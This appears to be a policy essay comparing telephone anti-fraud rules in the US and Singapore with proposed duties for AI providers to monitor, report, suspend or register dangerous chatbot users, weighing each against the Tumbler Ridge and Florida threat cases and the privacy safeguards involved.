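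Complaints about robocalls have fallen, even though the number of robocalls has hardly changed. The FCC received 906,622 informal complaints about robocalls from 2020 to 2024, which In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* describes as a significant decrease. The Federal Trade Commission, which runs the national Do Not Call list, received 3.4 million robocall complaints in fiscal year 2021 and 1.1 million in 2024. Blocking and labelling may have kept more of the bad calls from bothering people. But people may also have stopped answering unknown numbers or given up on complaining, and fraudsters have moved to text messages and apps.

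Caller authentication has spread slowly. In August 2026, more than five years after the original deadline, 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share yet, according to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). In the first half of 2025, large carriers signed 84% of the calls between them, but only 21% of calls involving smaller carriers had signatures, according to TNS (2025), another company that sells protection against robocalls.

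Older equipment is one reason for the gap, because a call loses its signature when it crosses a network that doesn't use internet technology. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* suggests that some carriers may deliberately route calls over such networks to hide that they signed them.

The signature levels help somewhat in identifying robocalls. In August, robocalls made up 1.6% of calls with a level A signature, 7.8% of those with level C, and 3.2% of all calls. But the ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave level A to 71% of the calls they signed. A carrier that earns money from robocalls has little reason to grade its customers honestly. TNS also reports falling confidence in level A, partly because of SIM boxes, devices full of SIM cards that make calls from elsewhere look like ordinary local mobile calls.

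Researchers could get better evidence by comparing scam calls from the removed companies with those from companies that were warned but kept, before and after August 2025. About 1,000 of the 2,411 companies that the FCC warned in December 2024 escaped the mass removals, presumably because most of them corrected their filings. The comparison could use call traces and calls to trap numbers, which belong to nobody and exist only to attract robocalls. One company has urged the FCC to combine these sources with its database. The comparison would be imperfect, since companies that answer the FCC's letters probably differ from those that don't, but it would be more useful than national totals.

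### Singapore's register and its rule on losses

Singapore has concentrated on text messages. The sender of a text can replace their phone number with a name. If a fraudster uses a bank's name, the phone will show the message in the same thread as the bank's real ones. In December 2021 fraudsters used this trick on customers of OCBC, a large bank. About 790 people lost a total of S$13.7 million.

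The government set up a voluntary register of sender names in March 2022 and made it compulsory at the end of January 2023. An organisation that wants to send texts under a name must register that name using its official business number. Texts sent under unregistered names arrive labelled "Likely-SCAM".

The regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, reported that scams by text fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. That fall can't all be attributed to the register. The comparison starts in the quarter of the OCBC scam, so a fall was likely anyway. In January 2022, banks also stopped putting links in their texts, and the register was still voluntary.

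Scams of all kinds kept rising, from 23,933 cases recorded by the police in 2021 to 31,728 in 2022 and 46,563 in 2023. The register may have made one method much harder while fraudsters turned to messaging apps and social media, which it doesn't cover.

Since December 2024 Singapore has also had a Shared Responsibility Framework, which sets out who bears the losses from certain scams. It applies when a fraudster poses as a real organisation, gets someone to enter their account details on a fake website, and uses the details to take their money. It does not cover investment and romance scams, in which victims make the payment themselves.

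Under the framework, the bank bears the whole loss if it failed in any of its set duties, such as alerting the customer to outgoing payments immediately. If the bank met its duties, but the scam came by text and the telephone company failed in its own duties, the telephone company pays. A telephone company must accept texts with sender names only from authorised distributors, block the rest, and filter out messages with known malicious links. If both companies met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

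A British bank may have to refund a victim even if it did nothing wrong, whereas a company in Singapore can avoid paying by completing a known list of tasks. Singapore's approach is more predictable for companies, but it leaves more losses with victims and gives companies little financial reason to do anything that isn't on the list. Singapore doesn't appear to have published how often banks or telephone companies have paid.

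### Why the telephone rules fit only some kinds of AI misuse

Carriers can meet most of these duties without listening to calls. They check where a call came from, who vouched for it and how many similar calls the same customer made. Singapore's filter examines the content of texts, but it looks for known malicious links and doesn't have to judge what the sender meant.

An AI provider could use similar signs to detect some kinds of misuse. Hundreds of accounts opened on the same day, paid for with related cards and sending nearly identical requests may belong to a fraud ring or to a company copying the model. The provider could notice this without having staff read the conversations. But a single teenager describing a shooting may have an ordinary account and habits, so only the teenager's words would give the provider a reason for concern.

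The telephone system's strongest sanction also comes from a regulator and falls on companies. The FCC gave the 14 companies it removed in September 2026 repeated notices, several chances to respond and a public order with reasons. A person banned by an AI provider may get none of these. But a process that takes two and a half years would be useless against someone planning an attack next week, and even the FCC wants a faster one.

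A deployer is the closest equivalent to a small carrier, since it brings its own customers to someone else's system. A rule modelled on the carriers' duties would make AI providers check their deployers and leave the deployers to check individual users.

However, excluding a deployer would probably work less well than excluding a carrier. An excluded carrier can't reach most American phones unless another carrier accepts its calls, and the FCC can order all other carriers to refuse them. An excluded deployer could download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, without needing another company to connect it.

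## Which arrangements have been proposed, and how would they handle real cases?

Banks and telephone companies must follow detailed rules about when to stop a customer, but most such rules for AI providers are still proposals. The proposals differ mainly in who decides that a user is dangerous.

Two cases are useful for testing the proposed arrangements. The Tumbler Ridge shooter described gun violence to ChatGPT in June 2025, but OpenAI's reviewers saw no credible and imminent plan. This case tests whether an arrangement would catch a dangerous person who makes no clear threat. The woman arrested in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up a sheriff's office, with no reported preparation beyond her own claim to have a new gun. Her case tests how an arrangement would treat someone who makes a clear threat but may not mean it.

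### Publishing the criteria

The least demanding proposal, which Canada's Bill C-34 adopts, is to make companies publish how they decide without telling them what to decide. Two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, had asked Canadian ministers for something stronger. They opposed a law built around reporting to the police, because it would expose private conversations and take effect only once harm was imminent. They also didn't want companies to set their thresholds alone. The regulator they proposed would know when each company tells the police and how it handles users in other countries, and could require changes.

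Bill C-34 would give its Digital Safety Commission part of this authority. According to the law firm Osler's summary, *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), the Commission could order a company to take any measure needed to comply with the Act, and the Federal Court could enforce the order. However, a company with weak criteria for when to tell the police would still comply with the Act, so the Commission would probably have no breach to correct unless regulations set a minimum standard.

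New York University's Center on Tech Policy would also require companies to follow the policy they publish. Its plan is described in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, named after the American telephone numbers for mental-health crises (988) and emergencies (911). Companies would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence after a person had reviewed them. They would keep their discretion over conversations that are worrying but not clearly illegal, and could direct some users to 988. They would have no general duty to monitor.

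Neither rule would clearly have changed what OpenAI did in June 2025, because the company had a threshold and its reviewers applied it. Publishing the threshold could have helped only if someone had read it beforehand and persuaded OpenAI to lower it. The New York plan would probably have left the shooter's conversations to the company's discretion. The Florida messages are closer to the standard for referral because they named a target, but the woman gave no date, so reviewers could disagree about whether the threat was imminent.

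Bill C-34 would offer little to a user who thinks a company wrongly reported them. Anyone in Canada could write to the Commission about a company's compliance, but the formal complaints process covers only CSAM and intimate images shared without consent on social media. Such users might benefit more from the Commission's power to give accredited researchers access to the data behind companies' safety plans, which might reveal a pattern of mistakes that no single user could see.

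### Sending help as well as police

On 3 December 2026, 21 American prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies about gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They want people to review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or a mental-health crisis team. They also want chatbots to switch to a crisis mode if a user shows both an interest in guns and violent or suicidal intent. The user couldn't end this mode by calling the conversation role play. That would stop people from using role play as an excuse, but a novelist who really was writing a story couldn't end the crisis mode either.

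A crisis team could matter in a case like Tumbler Ridge, because reviewers who think a conversation is too vague for the police might still agree to send a mental-health worker. But the team would need the user's address, so the company would face the same problem of identifying the person. A visit might also have achieved little in this case, since hospitals had already held the shooter involuntarily more than once, according to Diab. In the Florida case, reviewers would almost certainly have reported a threat to shoot deputies to the police.

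A contractor that provides crisis support for OpenAI and Anthropic is developing a gentler option, a tool that would direct ChatGPT users who show violent extremist tendencies to support from people and chatbots, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). ChatGPT had already recommended professional help to the Tumbler Ridge shooter hundreds of times, so another automatic suggestion probably wouldn't have made a difference, but a conversation with a person might have.

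### Protecting companies that act in good faith

The New York plan includes an idea related to a safe harbour, since it ties companies' accountability to whether they carry out their policies in good faith. No one appears to have drafted a full safe harbour for violent threats on chatbots, but the American law on CSAM reports offers a model. A company loses that law's protection if it acts with malice or recklessly disregards a substantial risk of physical injury. The recklessness exception would matter for threats, because a careless report can send armed officers to a harmless person's home.

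In the two test cases, a safe harbour would probably have changed little. Anthropic reported the Florida woman without a safe harbour designed for such threats, and OpenAI hasn't blamed the risk of a lawsuit for its decision not to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter. A safe harbour would do more where the law discourages a report, as the Stored Communications Act may when a company finds a romance scam that endangers nobody's life. But Congress would then have to permit the disclosure as well as protect the company from lawsuits over it.

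This would disadvantage wrongly reported users, who could no longer sue over an honest mistake. To offset this, legislators could protect only companies that have a person review each case, record their reasons and tell the user once any danger has passed.

### An expert body between companies and the police

*Closing the Reporting Gap*, Van Dort's article in the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science & Technology, proposes requiring companies to report serious threats to a tip line, as they do with CSAM. The tip line would consult an organisation of experts, who would decide, rather than the companies, whether to involve the police. Van Dort expects this to relieve companies of decisions they find difficult and to spare some harmless people a police visit.

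It is unclear how much companies would have to send. The article first suggests that they report whatever their software flags as a serious threat. It later describes a duty to report clear threats, and concedes that this might not resolve a case like Tumbler Ridge. The two approaches could produce very different numbers of reports. In the earlier invented example of a provider with a billion users, software flagged about 100,000 people and the company's reviewers cut that to about 1,100. If those were a year's cases, it would take about 30 full-time experts to spend half an hour on each of the 100,000, or six or seven to spend ten hours on each of the 1,100.

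Under the broad version, the experts would have received the Tumbler Ridge conversations, because OpenAI's software flagged them and about a dozen employees then reviewed them. Under the narrow version, OpenAI would probably not have shared them, for the same reason it didn't call the police. The experts would have received the Florida messages under either version and would probably have passed them on. The extra step could add hours of delay, so a company that believes an attack is about to happen should still be able to call the police directly.

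Diab thinks such a body would lack context just as companies do. He compares it to FINTRAC, the Canadian agency that receives banks' reports and decides which to forward. But FINTRAC can also consult some police databases. With similar access, experts might have learned about the earlier police visits to the shooter's home. That access is the best argument for an outside body, since no company should have it.

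It would also bring together private conversations and police files on people nobody has accused of a crime. A law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary, according to a statement on Bill C-34 that Canada's justice minister tabled in the House of Commons in October. The experts could come closer to meeting that test if they opened a police file only after finding the conversation itself worrying.

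A tip line could also receive the conversation without the user's name, then ask a judge for the name if its experts find a serious threat. This could answer part of an objection from EFF, an American digital-rights group, to a Brazilian decree that gets online platforms to report users and hand over identifying information, apparently without a court order.

American law would need changes too. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a private expert body would need its own exception. A governmental body could face the problem in *Ackerman* if its experts read more of a conversation than the company's staff had. The law should also specify what a report must contain. The statute on CSAM reports leaves most of their contents to the company's discretion, although Van Dort writes that they must include the complete communication. That discretion may help explain why so many reports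 contain too little information to use.

The article doesn't say who would appoint the experts or pay them, and it gives the user no notice and no way to object.

Canada has discussed a version that needs no new law. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, reportedly talked to Sam Altman about letting Canadian experts assess flagged ChatGPT conversations, according to Giansante. Solomon also obtained a promise that OpenAI would re-examine past cases under its new criteria, which could identify other people the company banned but never reported. Diab would like governments to negotiate similar agreements with the other large providers. Giansante, however, wants enforceable duties, because a company can abandon a voluntary agreement more easily than it can ignore a statute.

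### Limits on compulsory monitoring

None of the reporting duties described so far require companies to look for misuse. De Mello Barreto (2025) raises this concern in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI. Companies might even move their models onto users' own devices to avoid having anything to report.

De Mello Barreto therefore considers requiring companies to keep certain records, which the government could obtain only through legal process. The Supreme Court upheld a similar duty on banks in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). But chatbot conversations are more intimate than bank records, and the Court has since given digital data more protection. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a case about mobile phone location records, the Court considered how revealing the data was, how much of a person's life it covered and whether people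 could avoid creating it. People can still choose what to type into a chatbot, but avoiding AI will become harder as it spreads into ordinary software.

Monitoring might therefore need stronger safeguards than the banks' rules contain, and de Mello Barreto suggests several:

- Software would search only for signs, defined in advance, of particular catastrophic acts, such as building a biological weapon or hacking critical infrastructure.
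- Companies could not send the government unflagged conversations in bulk.
- They would delete the data they collected after a set period, unless a warrant preserved it.
- The police could use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if they came across evidence of something else.
- Independent boards would check that the monitoring did not spread to new subjects.
- Users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data.

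This system would cover neither test case, because the software wouldn't be looking for planned shootings. If it found one by accident, the limit on use might prevent the police from acting. Few legislators would accept that, so they would probably add an exception for any imminent danger to life. The exception would help prevent shootings, but it would also give companies and the police a reason to search for much more than biological weapons.

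The right to sue stands out because the other proposals mostly leave users to bear the consequences of mistakes. It would help a user whose data the company shared improperly, but not a harmless user whom the company reported while following the rules.

### Court orders and shared registers

A judge can order a company to keep an account closed, as one did in *Doe v. OpenAI*. The judge has to hear evidence, and the user can appeal if they know about the order. Bill C-34's Commission would find it harder to order a suspension, because the bill doesn't require companies to close anyone's account.

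An order would have added little at Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI had already closed the account it knew about. In Florida, a criminal court could bar the woman from using chatbots while she awaits trial. Florida police can also ask a court for an order to take away any gun she has, which would do more to protect the deputies.

Florida's attorney general has instead proposed heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. When a danger was missed, companies would bear more of the loss and victims less. The proposal might not apply to either test case, since OpenAI says ChatGPT repeatedly refused the shooter's prompts, and Claude isn't reported to have helped the Florida woman.

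De Mello Barreto comes closest to proposing a shared register of banned users. He suggests central reports that would alert other developers to risky users, but he doesn't explain how a user could correct an entry. Legislators could copy a right of correction from the rules on bank databases.

A register might have alerted another AI provider to the Tumbler Ridge shooter, if she had signed up there with the same details. It would not have helped OpenAI find her second ChatGPT account, because OpenAI would have been the source of the entry. A register could also harm the Florida woman, because an entry saying that she threatened a mass shooting could remain for years, even if a court acquits her, unless someone has a duty to update it.

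### Where the outcomes would differ

The Florida messages could reach the police under most of these arrangements. But only a limit on later use, such as de Mello Barreto's or the judge's approval that Cheon and colleagues suggest, would affect whether prosecutors could charge the woman for the words alone.

The arrangement most likely to have changed the Tumbler Ridge outcome is one in which an outside body sees everything that companies' software flags as a serious threat and can check police records, but even that might not have changed it. Van Dort and Giansante describe the flagged conversations only as scenarios involving gun violence, which is too little detail to tell whether experts would have found them more alarming than OpenAI did. It is also unclear what the police could lawfully have done in June 2025 about a teenager who had stated no plan. The Florida case is hard to judge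 without knowing whether the woman had the gun and whether she meant what she wrote.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Standard | Who bears the cost of a mistake | How the user can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria, as in Bill C-34 | The company | Its own | The user, or the victim of a missed threat | Write to the regulator, with no right to a ruling |
| Safe harbour | The company | Good faith | The user, who loses most claims against the company | Sue and show bad faith or recklessness |
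| Expert body | Outside experts | Serious threat, not yet defined | The user; whoever funds the body pays for needless reviews | Nothing proposed |
| Monitoring for catastrophic misuse | Software, with checks by an oversight board | Signs defined in advance | The company if it shares data improperly; otherwise the user | Sue over improper access or sharing |
| Court-ordered suspension | A judge | Depends on the law the judge applies | The user | A hearing and an appeal |
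| Shared register | The first company, then each company that reads the entry | Not yet defined | The user, at several companies | Ask for a correction, if the law provides for one |

### What each duty would require

A legislature that adopts any of these duties must make sure companies have the power to meet it. For each duty, the table lists the least intrusive power that would be enough and the safeguard that power requires.

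| Duty | Least power required | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Publish criteria and counts | None over users; the company only needs records of its own decisions | Remove details that identify users, and count the cases it decided not to refer |
| Interrupt a dangerous conversation | Software that checks each message as the model processes it, without storing it | Tell the user why, and set a deadline for ending any pause |
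| Have a person review serious flags | Staff access to the flagged conversation and its context | Limit who can read it, and record each time they do |
| Report clear threats the company knows about | Permission to send the relevant messages and identifying details to the police | Human review first, and notice to the user once the danger has passed |
| Send uncertain cases to an expert body | Permission to send conversations without names | A judge's approval before the body learns the name, and deletion of cases it rejects |
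| Close a dangerous account | A contractual right to suspend | Reasons, a quick review and an appeal to someone outside the company |
| Keep a banned person out | A way to link accounts, with identity checks only where weaker methods fail | Use it only after serious bans, delete documents promptly and let people contest a false match |
| Warn other companies | Permission to share an identifier and a brief reason | Each recipient investigates for itself, entries expire and corrections reach every recipient |
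| Keep records for investigators | Storage of flagged conversations for a fixed period | A warrant for access, and limits on later use |
| Search for catastrophic misuse | Automated scanning for signs defined in advance | An independent oversight board, and a right to sue over improper access or sharing |
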